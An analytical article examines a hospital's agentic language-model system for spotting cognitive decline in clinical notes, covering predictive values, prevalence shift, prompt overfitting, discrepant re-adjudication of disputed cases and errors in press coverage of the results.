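| 3% | 19 | 11 | 19 | 49% | 19% to 66% |

At 33% prevalence, the system would raise about 15 correct flags for each false alarm, but at 3% prevalence, half its flags would be wrong.

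CLAI writes that clinicians can trust a flag because specificity was 98%, which it calls "high precision". Precision means positive predictive value, not specificity. Both figures were high in the validation set, so the claim holds there, but it would not hold in a group with a prevalence of 3%.

The row that applies depends on whom a hospital screens. A memory clinic might have an even higher share of cases than the validation set. For older patients in general, the middle row is probably more accurate. Among older people in the same network who scored normally on a memory test, about 14% had a documented concern. At that prevalence, the system's positive predictive value would be about 83%, though prevalence in an ordinary clinic could be higher or lower.

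An older study from the same network shows how strongly the choice of records affects prevalence. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Earlier Detection* (Wang, Laurentiev and colleagues, 2021) describes a program trained to find cognitive decline in sections of clinical notes. Among sections chosen because they contained words such as "memory" or "forget", 29.4% described cognitive decline. Among sections drawn at random, only 3.45% did, even though all the notes came from people later diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment.

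The same study suggests that the lower rows of the table may be too pessimistic. The program's positive predictive value fell only from 85% in the keyword sections to 77% in the random ones, while its sensitivity stayed at 93%. Its specificity, calculated from the reported results, rose from roughly 93% to 99%, probably because many of the random sections had nothing to do with thinking or memory and were easy to dismiss. If specificity had not risen, the positive predictive value would have dropped to about a third.

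Something similar could happen with Tian's system. Healthy patients in a general clinic may have notes about knees and blood pressure, which are less likely to mislead a language model than the notes in a selected registry. But unlike the 2021 program, which classified short sections, Tian's system classifies whole patients, whose many notes create more chances for a false alarm. Only a test on the intended patients would show which effect is larger.

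### Patients without a flag

pharmaphorum's *Autonomous AI can spot cognitive decline in medical notes* explains specificity as "ruling out negative cases" and calls the system's result near-perfect. A reader could take this to mean that a patient whom the system does not flag almost certainly has no cognitive concern. In the reconstructed validation set, 99 patients had no flag, and 16 of them had a concern according to the clinicians' labels. That is about one in six.

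The 98% specificity was measured only on patients without a cognitive concern. A program that never flagged anyone would have a specificity of 100% but find no cases. To interpret the absence of a flag, a doctor needs the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged people who do not have the condition. This was about 84% in the validation set.

This figure improves as concerns become rarer. In a group of 1,000 with 10% prevalence, 38 of the 920 unflagged people would have a concern, or about 4%. At 3% prevalence, the share would be just over 1%, mainly because a person picked at random from that group would have only a 3% chance of having a concern. In every group, the system would still miss 38% of the people with a concern.

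Suppose the system does not flag a woman whose daughter is worried about her mother's memory. If the doctor takes this to mean her memory is fine and postpones a memory test, the woman may be worse off than if nobody had run the system. The daughter's worry is evidence, and the doctor should act on it whether or not the system flags the woman.

Whether 16 missed patients are too many depends on the alternative. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit, which is the share of patients correctly flagged minus the share wrongly flagged, with the second share weighted by the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of finding a case. A simple version of this comparison uses the reconstructed counts and assumes that a clinic could formally assess all 127 patients and would identify all 42 with a concern. Assessing only the 28 flagged patients would find 26 of those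 42. Assessing the other 99 would find the remaining 16 but be unnecessary for 83, or about five unnecessary assessments for each additional person found.

If the clinic was willing to do five unnecessary assessments to find one more person, it would do better to assess everybody in such a group. At 10% prevalence, assessing everybody would mean about 23 unnecessary assessments for each extra person found, and at 3% about 83. So the flags save the most work where concerns are rare, even though a larger share of them are wrong there. Real assessments also miss people, so assessing everybody would be somewhat less attractive than this calculation suggests.

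### Conflicting figures in the press

At the end of refinement, the system's overall agreement with the clinicians on the refinement set works out to about 93%. Live Science wrote that the system "agreed with the clinicians about 91% of the time", but that figure was the sensitivity, which covers only the patients whom clinicians had labelled as having a concern.

The two numbers are close, but the mistake distorts the comparison that follows. The article describes the 62% from the validation set as a drop in accuracy, so a reader would think that agreement with the clinicians had fallen from 91% to 62%. In the reconstructed counts, the system and the clinicians agreed on 109 of 127 validation patients, or 86%. Overall agreement fell by about seven percentage points, while sensitivity fell by 29. The drop in sensitivity matters more in a screening tool, but sensitivity is measured on only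 a third of the patients.

Sensitivity was high in the refinement set and dropped in the validation set. Fierce Healthcare mistakenly reported that the significant drop occurred in the refinement set.

In April 2026, the New England Council's *Mass General Brigham researchers harness AI to detect early signs of Alzheimer's* said that the tool accurately detected early signs of possible cognitive problems "88 percent of the time", and referred readers to the *Boston Globe*. The wording sounds like sensitivity, but the item does not define the figure, which matches neither the validation sensitivity of 62% nor the 91% from refinement.

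One possible explanation is that someone combined the results of the two tests. If the refinement set contained the roughly 73 patients left over from the 200, the system would have classified about 68 of them correctly. Adding the 109 classified correctly in the validation set gives 177 of 200, or 88.5%. This is a guess, and even if it is right, the figure would mix new patients with patients the agents had practised on. The best single figure for the system's ability to detect cognitive concerns in new patients is 62%.

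### Was it "high accuracy"?

In the subtitle of its release, Mass General Brigham says that the system "achieved high accuracy in validation studies". Its accuracy in the technical sense, the share of all patients classified correctly, was about 86% in the validation set. A program that flagged nobody would have scored 67%, because two thirds of the patients had no cognitive concern. The system clearly did better than that, but 86% is less impressive than it sounds given that baseline.

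Accuracy is almost meaningless for rarer conditions. When Cagan and colleagues used Pythia to look for brain fog, which appeared in 3% of their notes, some versions of the prompt found none of the cases in the validation set. Those versions were still 95% to 97% accurate because brain fog was absent from nearly all the notes. Based on these results, the team warned that standard measures can hide a complete failure.

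Tian's system did not fail in that way. It rarely flagged the wrong patient in the group that the team tested, so "high accuracy" is fair in that sense, though the evidence comes from about 85 people in one hospital network. But the release presents the system as a way to screen for a condition that doctors often miss, and most readers would expect an accurate screening tool to find most of the cases. This one missed more than a third of the cases that clinicians had found in the records. The release gives the 62% figure and calls it a calibration challenge, but only near the end, while the 98% figure appears in the opening paragraph.

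The team's descriptions of the system conflict. Lidia Moura told TechTarget that it was "a big cast-net screening tool". Such a tool would normally raise many false alarms in order to miss few people. The same article says that the researchers expected the lower sensitivity because they had designed the system to be conservative. A conservative system misses more people in order to raise few false alarms. The validation results fit the second description much better, with two false alarms and 16 missed patients.

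## Why did it miss more patients in the second test?

The team attributes the fall in sensitivity, from 91% to 62%, to a "prevalence shift" between the two datasets. Half of the refinement set was positive for a cognitive concern, compared with only a third of the patients in the validation set. CLAI names threshold optimization, prevalence-aware recalibration and cost-sensitive learning as remedies. HealthDay also attributes the fall to a change in prevalence.

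However, a change in prevalence does not by itself lower sensitivity. Something else must have differed between the two tests, and the right remedy depends on what it was.

### The effect of prevalence alone

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a concern whom the system flags, so it does not depend on the number of patients without one. The specialist reads one patient's notes at a time, with no information about the rest of the group, so it would give the woman with the electricity bill the same answer in either set. If the team removed about half of the patients without a concern from the validation set, prevalence would return to 50%, but the system would still find the same 26 of 42 cases.

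F1 does depend on prevalence, because positive predictive value does. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives a formula for any prevalence φ, where a is sensitivity and b is specificity:

F1 = 2 ÷ (1/a + 1/PPV), with PPV = aφ ÷ (aφ + (1 − b)(1 − φ))

The table uses the sensitivity (91%) and specificity (about 95%) from the refinement results and changes only the number of patients without a concern.

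| | Half have a concern | A third have a concern |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients with a concern | 100 | 100 |
| Patients without a concern | 100 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 91 | 91 |
| Missed | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms | 5 | 10 |
| F1 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Prevalence alone would therefore have lowered F1 by about 0.02, but F1 fell by 0.19, to 0.74. Specificity in the validation set was also 98%, higher than the value used in the table. With that specificity, F1 would have stayed at 0.93 if sensitivity had still been 91%, so the whole fall comes from the extra missed patients.

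In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) compared programs' scores on 30 medical image tasks, using balanced test sets and sets in which one class outnumbered another by up to ten to one. F1 changed by as much as 0.46, while balanced accuracy remained reliable. For a yes-or-no task, balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. In Tian's study, it fell from about 93% to 80%, which a change in prevalence alone would not cause.

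Prevalence could still matter indirectly, by affecting which prompt was chosen. Godau and colleagues found that a cut-off tuned on a balanced set was no longer the best when the balance changed. Where cases are rarer, the best cut-off is usually stricter, because more healthy people could set off a false alarm. A prompt tuned at 50% prevalence should therefore be too lenient at 33%, but Tian's system was too strict.

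### Would the proposed remedies work?

The three remedies were designed for programs that give each patient a score. Threshold optimization changes the score above which the program flags someone. Recalibration adjusts the scores to match actual rates, so that, for example, about 30% of patients with a score of 30% have the condition. Cost-sensitive learning trains the program with a larger penalty for missing a case than for a false alarm.

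Pythia's specialist answers yes or no, so it has no threshold to adjust. A hospital could create one from the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no", which anyone who runs Llama locally can read. Flagging every patient whose probability of "yes" is above, say, 20% would catch patients the system had narrowly missed, but also raise more false alarms. There were so few false alarms in the validation set that there is room for more. A lower threshold would not help much with patients whose probability of "yes" is close to zero.

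Recalibrating for a lower prevalence would probably make the system miss even more people. Suppose a program calibrated on the balanced set, which has one patient without a concern for each patient with one, estimates a patient's chance of having a concern at 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. The validation set has two patients without a concern for each patient with one, so the odds halve to 3 to 4, a chance of 43%. If the program flags patients above 50%, it no longer flags this patient. The adjustment makes sense if the aim is to be right as often as possible, and it reduced the share of wrong decisions by an average of 25% in Godau and colleagues' image tasks. But here it would reduce the number of people flagged, and Tian's system already flags too few.

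The method also assumes that people with the condition look the same in both settings and only their number differs. If that had been true of Tian's two sets, sensitivity would have stayed about the same, apart from chance.

Pythia does not train the model, so it has no exact equivalent of cost-sensitive learning. The closest options would be to set a higher target for sensitivity, or to choose the final prompt by a score that counts one missed patient as heavily as several false alarms. Either would suit a screening tool better than F1. But they would only help if some prompt could find the missed patients, and a different prompt cannot correct every error. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) rewrote the instructions for a panel of three language-model agents that judged whether evidence supported a claim. Of 120 new items, the panel got 49 wrong under every set of instructions Ji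 tried.

A lower threshold or a higher sensitivity target could help, whatever caused the fall in sensitivity. The prevalence explanation implies neither change, and the remedy it does imply would have the opposite effect. The researchers also told TechTarget that the AI would need to be validated in the population where it would be used, which would at least reveal the problem.

### Could it have been chance?

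The validation set contained only about 42 patients with a concern, but a system with a true sensitivity of 91% would miss 16 or more of 42 patients less than once in a million tests.

That calculation treats the 91% as exact, but that figure also comes from a small group. If the refinement set was the roughly 73 patients outside the validation set, about 36 of them had a concern, and the 95% interval for the AI's sensitivity in that set is about 77% to 97%. The interval for the validation set is 47% to 75%, just below that range, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. But chance may have made a moderate drop look steep, because these numbers are compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about 10 to 45 percentage points.

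### Subtler cases

A test can lose sensitivity because the cases in a new group are harder to recognise. This is an example of the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to a 1978 paper by David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein, and illustrates it with a hypothetical pregnancy test. The test would look better in an antenatal clinic, where almost everyone is either clearly pregnant or clearly not, than in the wider community, where some women are in the earliest stages of pregnancy.

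The effect arises because most conditions are a matter of degree. Diabetes, for instance, is diagnosed from a chosen level of blood glucose, and an imperfect test mostly misclassifies people close to that threshold. In a healthier population, fewer people have diabetes, and a larger share of those who do are only just over the threshold. The test therefore misses a larger share of cases, which lowers its sensitivity. Its specificity rises because most people without diabetes are further below the threshold. When Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this, sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30 percentage points as prevalence changed.

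Tian's results moved in the same directions, with lower sensitivity and slightly higher specificity, though the rise in specificity could easily be chance. Clinical notes vary in how much someone has written down. One patient's notes may describe memory loss at every visit, while another's contain a single remark from a daughter. Mass General Brigham reports that the system did well with full narratives but poorly when a concern appeared only in the problem list, a summary of a patient's conditions, with no supporting text. If the validation set had more patients of that kind, sensitivity would have fallen. The team may mean this by a prevalence shift, since prevalence and the difficulty of the cases often change together. But they are separate causes, and adjusting for prevalence doesn't correct for difficulty.

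The size of the fall is harder to explain by prevalence. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*. They compared the odds of detecting a true case, meaning the number detected for each one missed. Within groups of similar studies, these odds were 1.47 times as high in the quarter with the highest prevalence as in the quarter with the lowest. A change of that size would lower a sensitivity of 91% to about 87%. In Tian's study, the number of cases detected for each one missed fell from about 10 to 1.6, a sixfold change. An earlier analysis by Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, found no systematic effect of prevalence on sensitivity, although specificity tended to be lower where prevalence was higher.

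These are averages over many kinds of test, and the effect can be much larger when researchers choose the cases themselves. In a hypothetical example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity of 97% in a study that compares patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, but 72% in the general population. Murad and colleagues left out studies that recruit patients with and without a disease separately, partly because such studies may have an unrealistic mix of patients.

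Tian's refinement set was half positive by design, and the size of the spectrum effect depends on how the team picked those positive patients. The effect could be large if the team chose clear examples for the agents to learn from, because the validation cases would then be subtler and easier to miss. But if it divided the registry's positive patients between the two sets at random, the validation cases would be no subtler on average.

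Suppose the prompt finds 95% of patients whose notes describe their trouble clearly and 40% of those whose notes only hint at it. For sensitivity to fall from 91% in the first set to 62% in the second, the share of clear cases would have to fall from 93% to 40%. Randomly dividing the same registry would almost never produce such a large difference.

### A conservative prompt

The team's other explanation is that the system was designed to be conservative. For example, Estiri told Live Science that it did not flag patients unless their notes directly described a problem with memory or thinking, even if a diagnosis was listed elsewhere in the record.

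The strictness of the agents' prompt cannot by itself explain why the system missed so many more patients in the second test, because the prompt would have been just as strict in the refinement set, where sensitivity was 91%. Strictness could only have caused the fall in combination with a difference between the patients. A strict prompt misses many more patients when their cases are often poorly described than when nearly all are well described, and a lenient prompt would miss fewer of the poorly described cases. A hospital with brief notes should therefore expect this system to miss more patients than it did in Boston.

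Some of the apparent misses may also have been errors in the reference labels, which would lower the measured sensitivity even where the prompt worked correctly.

### A prompt fitted too closely to the refinement set

A program is overfitted when it has adapted to its practice examples in ways that do not help with new ones. This can happen to a prompt even though the model never changes. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *TextReg* how automatic rewriting makes prompts longer and fills them with rules that apply to fewer and fewer cases. In one of their examples, a model has to count objects. An instruction to list every item before counting helps with any input, but a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables helps only when there are tomatoes.

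Pythia can have the same problem because it builds each new prompt from explanations of particular mistakes. The signs it adds after missing the woman in the invented note help the model flag her and patients like her. They may not help it flag a man who got lost driving home from his brother's house, and a long list of other signs might even make it less likely to do so. A rule that Pythia adds to remove one false alarm can also exclude a real case in the next group of patients.

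The refinement score can also be too high because of luck. If a program tries several prompts that are about equally good, the one it chooses will have the best score partly by chance, and that score tends to drop on new cases. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) gives an example from outside medicine. An optimizer chose its best prompt on 24 tasks, and the gain over the starting prompt was smaller on 500 new tasks, which the paper attributes to choosing on a small, noisy sample. The chosen prompt still scored higher than the original on the new tasks, at 0.78 against 0.70. Tian's agents may likewise have both an inflated refinement score and a real improvement.

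The evidence from medical text is mixed. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) used the optimizer GEPA to help language models find mistakes in notes. It reports gains across the board, but also suspected overfitting in one model's prompt. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) ran an automatic revision loop on 150 discharge summaries and found almost the same result on 150 new ones. However, it measured agreement between prompts, and prompts can agree on a wrong answer, so it is weak evidence that a prompt's accuracy would hold up equally well on new notes.

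### The experts' prompt lost much less

The team scored the expert-driven workflow on the same two sets. Its F1 fell by 0.06, from 0.87 to 0.81, while the agentic workflow's fell by 0.19.

The team's explanation, lower prevalence, could account for most of the experts' fall in F1 but only about a tenth of the agents' larger fall. The experts' F1 of 0.87 in the balanced set could mean that sensitivity and specificity were both 87%. If both stayed there while prevalence dropped to a third, F1 would be 0.82, almost exactly the experts' validation score. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%, F1 would also have started at 0.87 but dropped only to 0.85.

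If the validation cases had simply been much harder to recognise, the experts' prompt should also have done much worse. It did only slightly worse, which suggests that the problem was at least partly in the agents' prompt. That prompt may have been overfitted, too strict or both. The experts had also refined their prompts, but agents can keep revising without tiring, so they have more chances to fit a prompt to the quirks of a small set.

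The comparison cannot prove that the agents' prompt was overfitted. That prompt was stricter, so harder cases could have hurt it more even without overfitting. The experts also worked with three language models, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than the prompts. Some of it could also be due to chance. If the agents' F1 had fallen by only 0.06, it would have been 0.87, just above the rough 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.84 for their validation score, and the other three scores are uncertain too.

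### The follow-up: revision that made prompts worse

A month after the study came out, Cagan and colleagues reported that Pythia could make its own prompts worse. In their 400 notes, shortness of breath appeared in 23%, chest pain in 12% and brain fog (trouble with memory and concentration that some people have after COVID-19) in 3%. The team ran the loop for all seven rounds on each symptom and scored every prompt on both halves of the notes.

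| | Brain fog | Chest pain | Shortness of breath |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approximate cases in 200 notes | 6 | 24 | 46 |
| Validation F1, round 1 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Validation F1, round 7 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Best validation F1 in any round | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Guiding agent: F1 on revision notes | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Guiding agent: validation F1 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Selector agent: validation F1 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
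| Experts' word list: validation F1 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

F1 scores for all three symptoms were lower after seven rounds than after one. For brain fog, validation sensitivity swung between 100% and zero. The loop tightened the prompt to reduce false alarms, which made it miss true cases, then loosened it to catch them again, and each change went too far. In rounds 3 and 6, the prompt found none of the roughly six cases, yet its accuracy stayed at 95% or more.

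Pythia returns to the previous prompt when F1 drops, but this rule did not prevent the problem. The rule uses F1 on the revision notes, which probably also contained about six cases of brain fog, so a single note could determine whether a rewrite counted as an improvement.

Rarer symptoms did not consistently suffer larger losses, although Cagan and colleagues write that the damage was "inversely proportional to class prevalence". Brain fog, the rarest symptom, lost the largest share of its F1, at 64%, but shortness of breath, the most common, lost 45%, while chest pain lost only 17%. A larger number of cases evidently does not guarantee stability, since the validation score of the prompt for shortness of breath fell from its peak of 0.76 in round 6 to 0.41 in round 7.

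The team tried two ways of stopping the damage. The first was a guiding agent that redirected the system whenever a round brought no improvement. On the notes used for revision, it reduced the swings and reached an F1 of 0.47 for brain fog, but on the validation notes it scored zero. It also did worse than the round 1 prompt on chest pain and only matched that prompt on shortness of breath.

The second was the selector agent, which chose among the prompts only after the last round. It avoided the collapses, but it chose round 1 for every symptom. If round 1 used the starting prompt, which was just the symptom's name, revision contributed nothing to the final results. If it used the first rewrite, one revision was enough. Cagan and colleagues' results are good evidence for keeping old prompts and choosing among them afterwards, but little evidence for repeated revision.

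The paper's most striking figure is a 331% improvement over the experts' word list in finding brain fog. But the list flagged every note and had an F1 of only 0.058, so the improvement brought Pythia's F1 to just 0.25. With six cases, Pythia would get that score by finding one and raising one false alarm, or by finding all six and raising 36. The best prompt for brain fog, from round 2, scored 0.44, which the team says approaches clinical usefulness. But finding two cases instead of one, with the same single false alarm, would raise F1 from 0.25 to 0.44.

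The gap between 0.47 and zero is the most relevant result for Tian's study. Both halves of the data came from the same collection of notes and had about the same share of cases, but the prompt still failed on the new notes. Pythia can therefore lose accuracy even when prevalence stays the same.

It is less clear how much of the original fall this explains. In the follow-up, the validation score was 0.09 below the revision score for chest pain and slightly above it for shortness of breath. Tian's refinement set probably had about 36 positive patients, between the numbers for these two symptoms, so the original gap of 0.19 is larger than the follow-up suggests overfitting would cause. But the original study used a much smaller model and several notes per patient, and either could have made overfitting worse.

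### How to find the cause

The team could investigate the drop by scoring its earlier prompts on both sets. The starting prompt would be the most useful, because the agents had not yet fitted it to anything. Suppose it found 70% of the cases in the refinement set. If it also found about 70% in the validation set, the cases were equally hard, and overfitting would be the most likely reason the finished prompt did worse. If it found only 45%, the validation cases were harder. Scoring the prompts from the rounds in between would show in which round the gap between the two sets appeared.

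Reading the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" would test whether the prompt was merely too strict. If most of the 16 missed patients had a probability of "yes" just under one half, lowering the threshold would catch them. If the probabilities were close to zero, the system had failed to recognise the signs at all. Clinicians could also grade how clearly each patient's notes describe the concern, without knowing the system's answers. Comparing sensitivity among patients with the same grade would show how much of the fall in sensitivity came from subtler cases. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend this kind of subgroup analysis for diagnostic tests.

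The most decisive experiment would be to pool the 200 patients and randomly divide them again many times, keeping the refinement set half positive and the validation set one-third positive. The positive cases in the two sets would then be equally subtle on average. The agents would write a new prompt for each division. If sensitivity still fell by about 29 points on average, the cause would be overfitting. If the fall nearly disappeared, the original validation set must have contained harder cases, whether by design or by chance. Pythia could run this test unattended, using the clinicians' existing labels.

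## Who was right when the AI and the reviewers disagreed?

These experiments would treat the clinicians' labels as correct, but clinicians can misjudge a chart too. Tian's team therefore arranged a re-adjudication, a second expert review of patients whom the AI and the clinicians had classified differently. HealthDay reports that the AI was right in seven (44%) of the 16 cases it had apparently missed.

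### The second review

Mass General Brigham says that "an independent expert" re-evaluated each disputed case, while Live Science and Fierce Healthcare refer to several experts. According to Live Science, the experts reread the medical records without knowing whether the clinicians or the AI had made each classification. An expert who knew the source might have favoured a colleague's judgement or wanted the new system to succeed. But if the experts knew that every case was disputed, they may have overturned labels more readily than they would have in ordinary charts.

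It is less clear what question the experts answered, since the original reviewers had seen complete records and the AI had seen only the notes. If the experts looked for a concern anywhere in the record and found none, the original label was wrong. If they asked only whether the AI's answer was reasonable given the notes, the label could still be right, because the evidence could be in a test report the AI never received. Live Science's account suggests the first question. CLAI suggests the second, since it calls the AI's judgements defensible "based on the available evidence".

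### 44% or 58%?

According to the hospital's release, which TechTarget repeats, the expert supported the AI in 58% of disagreements. That figure covers all disagreements, including false alarms, while the 44% covers only apparent misses. Live Science wrongly gives 44% as the share of all disputed records.

If the reconstructed counts are right, the 58% cannot come from the validation set alone. On those counts, the experts sided with the AI on seven of the set's 16 misses. Even if they had also sided with it on both of the set's false alarms, that would have been nine of 18 cases, or 50%. The release does not give the number of cases behind the 58%, so the 44% is easier to interpret. It is still rough, because with only 16 cases its 95% confidence interval runs from 23% to 67%.

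Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham develops autonomous AI* takes the 58% as a sign that the AI often identified reasonable concerns that the first reviewers had overlooked. But in the seven known reversals, those reviewers had labelled the patients as having a concern, the AI had not flagged them, and the experts agreed with the AI. An overlooked concern would be a case where the AI flagged a patient, the reviewers saw no concern, and the experts agreed with the AI. The validation set had at most two of those.

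### The case for doubting the labels

Hossein Estiri said in the release that the team had expected to find AI errors but often found "defensible judgments based on the evidence in the notes". CLAI argues that the result challenges the assumption that human annotation is always the gold standard.

Other evidence from the same hospital network suggests that a second clinician would also have disputed some of the labels. Massachusetts General Hospital reports that in an earlier project, reviewers who read charts by hand agreed on patients' cognitive status with a kappa of 0.80, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two reviewers agreed that well on a yes-or-no label, and each found a concern in a third of the patients, they would still disagree on about 9% of patients, or about 11 in a group the size of the validation set. The AI and the clinicians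 disagreed on 18. The comparison is rough because the earlier project used different patients and finer categories.

Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) say in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* that errors in the labels usually make a new test look worse than it is. They describe a hypothetical test that finds 98% of true cases but appears to find only 67%, because the method used to check it is often wrong.

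The AI's strict prompt is a likelier explanation for the pattern of disagreements in Tian's study than careless labelling. Tired reviewers would overlook some concerns as well as imagine others, so the AI would flag a fair number of patients whom they had labelled as having none. It flagged only two such patients, but did not flag 16 whom the reviewers had labelled as having a concern. If the prompt is the cause, many of the disagreements were about how much evidence a cognitive concern needs, rather than simple misreadings of the chart.

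### What the seven reversals do to the score

If the experts were right about all seven patients, the validation set had 35 patients with a concern instead of 42. The AI found 26 of them, so its sensitivity was 74% instead of 62%, but it still missed nine, or about one in four.

The agents' F1 would rise from 0.74 to 0.83. That isn't directly comparable with the expert-driven workflow's 0.81, which was scored against the original labels. The workflow's score would rise too if the experts' prompt had also left those seven patients unflagged.

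A larger problem is that rechecking only the disagreements can raise the AI's score but not lower it. Each reversal turns an apparent error into a correct answer, and nobody rechecks the answers already counted as correct. If the team had decided each of the 16 misses by coin toss, it would have reversed eight on average, and sensitivity would have risen to 76%, slightly higher than with the experts' verdicts. The experts were presumably much better judges than a coin, but the rise in the score doesn't show that.

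Hawkins and colleagues show what a full correction would need. They divide the errors in a reference label into four groups, which here would be:

- *a*: patients with a concern whom only the AI identified
- *b*: patients with a concern whom neither the AI nor the clinicians identified
- *c*: patients without a concern whom both wrongly identified as having one
- *d*: patients without a concern whom only the clinicians identified as having one

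With the reconstructed counts, the true sensitivity is:

Sensitivity = (26 + a − c) ÷ (42 + a + b − c − d)

Re-adjudication can reveal *a* and *d*, because the AI and the clinicians disagree about those patients, but not *b* or *c*. The 74% comes from setting *d* to seven and the others to zero, which assumes that the AI and the clinicians were right whenever they agreed.

The AI and the reviewers agreed that 83 patients had no cognitive concern. If five of those patients did have one, sensitivity would be 26 of 40, or 65%. If seven did, it would be 62%, the same as before the re-adjudication.

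| Assumption | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The original labels are correct | 26 | 16 | 62% |
| The experts are right about the seven reversals | 26 | 9 | 74% |
| A coin decides the 16 misses | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| The seven reversals are right, and both sides missed five cases | 26 | 14 | 65% |

The AI and the reviewers probably missed some of the same cases, though nobody knows how many. They relied largely on the same notes, so a vague remark could mislead both. The agents could also have written the clinicians' mistakes into the prompt, leading the AI to make the same ones.

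The earlier Massachusetts General Hospital project shows that agreement between reviewers can be weak evidence that their labels are correct. Two teams labelled 100 patients using software that ranked the notes and highlighted keywords. The teams agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.89) but less with the older manual labels (0.68 and 0.65). The software may have helped both teams find evidence that the manual reviewers had missed, or led both to overlook the same things.

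### Discrepant analysis

Statisticians call rechecking only the disagreements *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, advises companies against using it to correct their results. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example in which a new test and an older one agree about 211 of 220 people. A definitive test then shows that the new test was right about eight of the other nine. After these corrections, the new test appears to find 45 of 46 people with the condition, or 98%.

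In the example, the definitive test's results are also available for everyone else. Six people whom both tests had cleared have the condition, and one whom both had identified does not. The new test actually found 44 of the 51 people with the condition, or 86%. Its score before any correction was 91%, so the correction moved it further from the true figure.

Hawkins and colleagues point out that the corrected sensitivity is always higher than the original, but that either can be closer to the truth. Tian's 74% could therefore be a better estimate than 62%, but we can't tell from the re-adjudication alone which is closer.

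The FDA also objects to settling disputes with a person or test that is not the best available method of establishing the condition, because it says this gives little or no useful information about the new test's performance. A second chart review is much the same method as the first. But the FDA's advice is meant for all kinds of diagnostic tests, and it seems a little too strict for chart review. A careful second reader can catch a clear mistake, such as a note about a husband's memory that the first reviewer took to be about the patient, but cannot find memory trouble that nobody wrote down.

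The hospital and the research group still give the validation sensitivity as 62% and did not use the reversals to raise it. Laboratory researchers are not always as restrained. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026), a separate laboratory retested the disputed samples without knowing the original results, and the researchers reported its findings without changing their main figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* (2026) instead reports that agreement on positive results "improved to 95.3%" after a second round of testing on disputed results.

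The usual remedy is to recheck some of the agreed cases as well. Hawkins and colleagues give an example with 3,000 invented specimens, in which applying a perfect test to 200 from each of the four combinations of results, 800 in all, gives about the same precision as testing 1,450 people directly. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) reviewed 209 articles on judging tests without a perfect standard. They say that discrepant analysis is typically not recommended, and that researchers still need to establish whether adding agreed cases removes enough of the bias.

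The extra work would be modest for Tian's team. The AI and the clinicians agreed about only 109 patients in the validation set, so experts could reread all of those charts. Mixing them with the 18 disputed charts would also improve the blinding, because the experts could no longer assume that each case was debatable.

### The errors that remained

The hospital found two patterns in the AI's real errors: concerns that appeared only in a problem list, and clinical indicators that the AI failed to recognise.

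An invented note illustrates the first kind:

> Problems: hypertension, osteoarthritis, mild cognitive impairment. Here for right knee pain, worse on stairs. Discussed injection. Return in three months.

A clinician would count this patient as having a cognitive concern, because the diagnosis is in the record. The AI probably would not, because the rest of the note is about a knee. A listed diagnosis is surely reason enough to suggest an assessment, though the AI's approach has some merit, because a problem list can carry an old or mistaken entry for years.

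Cases like this one also make the re-adjudication harder to interpret. According to Estiri, the experts often sided with the AI when the notes didn't directly describe cognitive problems, even if the record listed a diagnosis. Yet the hospital counts it as an error when the AI misses a diagnosis that appears in a problem list without a description. Both judgements could be right if the AI was shown the diagnosis in some cases but not in others. "No" was the best available answer when the diagnosis was in a part of the record the AI never saw, but if the diagnosis was in the notes, the AI gave it too little weight. If this doesn't explain the difference, the experts may have treated similar patients differently.

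Missing a diagnosis that is already on the problem list may do little harm, because the patient's doctor can see it there. A hospital could also find such patients with a simple search of the lists.

Unrecognised indicators are more worrying. The release does not name them, but one could be a prescription for donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's dementia, or a line such as "MoCA 19/30", a low score on a common cognitive test. Either might be the only sign in a patient's notes. A hospital could list such drugs and scores in the standard operating procedure, but it would first have to find out which ones the model had missed, starting with the nine upheld errors.

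### Is "no evidence in the notes" a correct answer?

The answer depends on what the AI is supposed to detect. Four invented patients show the difference:

| Patient | Evidence in the notes | Evidence in the full record | Impaired on formal testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman who keeps asking about the same bill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A man with a poor memory score in a scanned report | No | Yes | Yes |
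| A woman who hides her confusion from her doctor | No | No | Yes |
| A man whose forgetfulness ended when he stopped taking sleeping pills | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose the AI flags the woman with the bill and the man who took sleeping pills. Judged by the notes, it has made no mistakes. Judged by the full record, it has found two of three cases. Judged by formal testing, it has found one of three and raised a false alarm.

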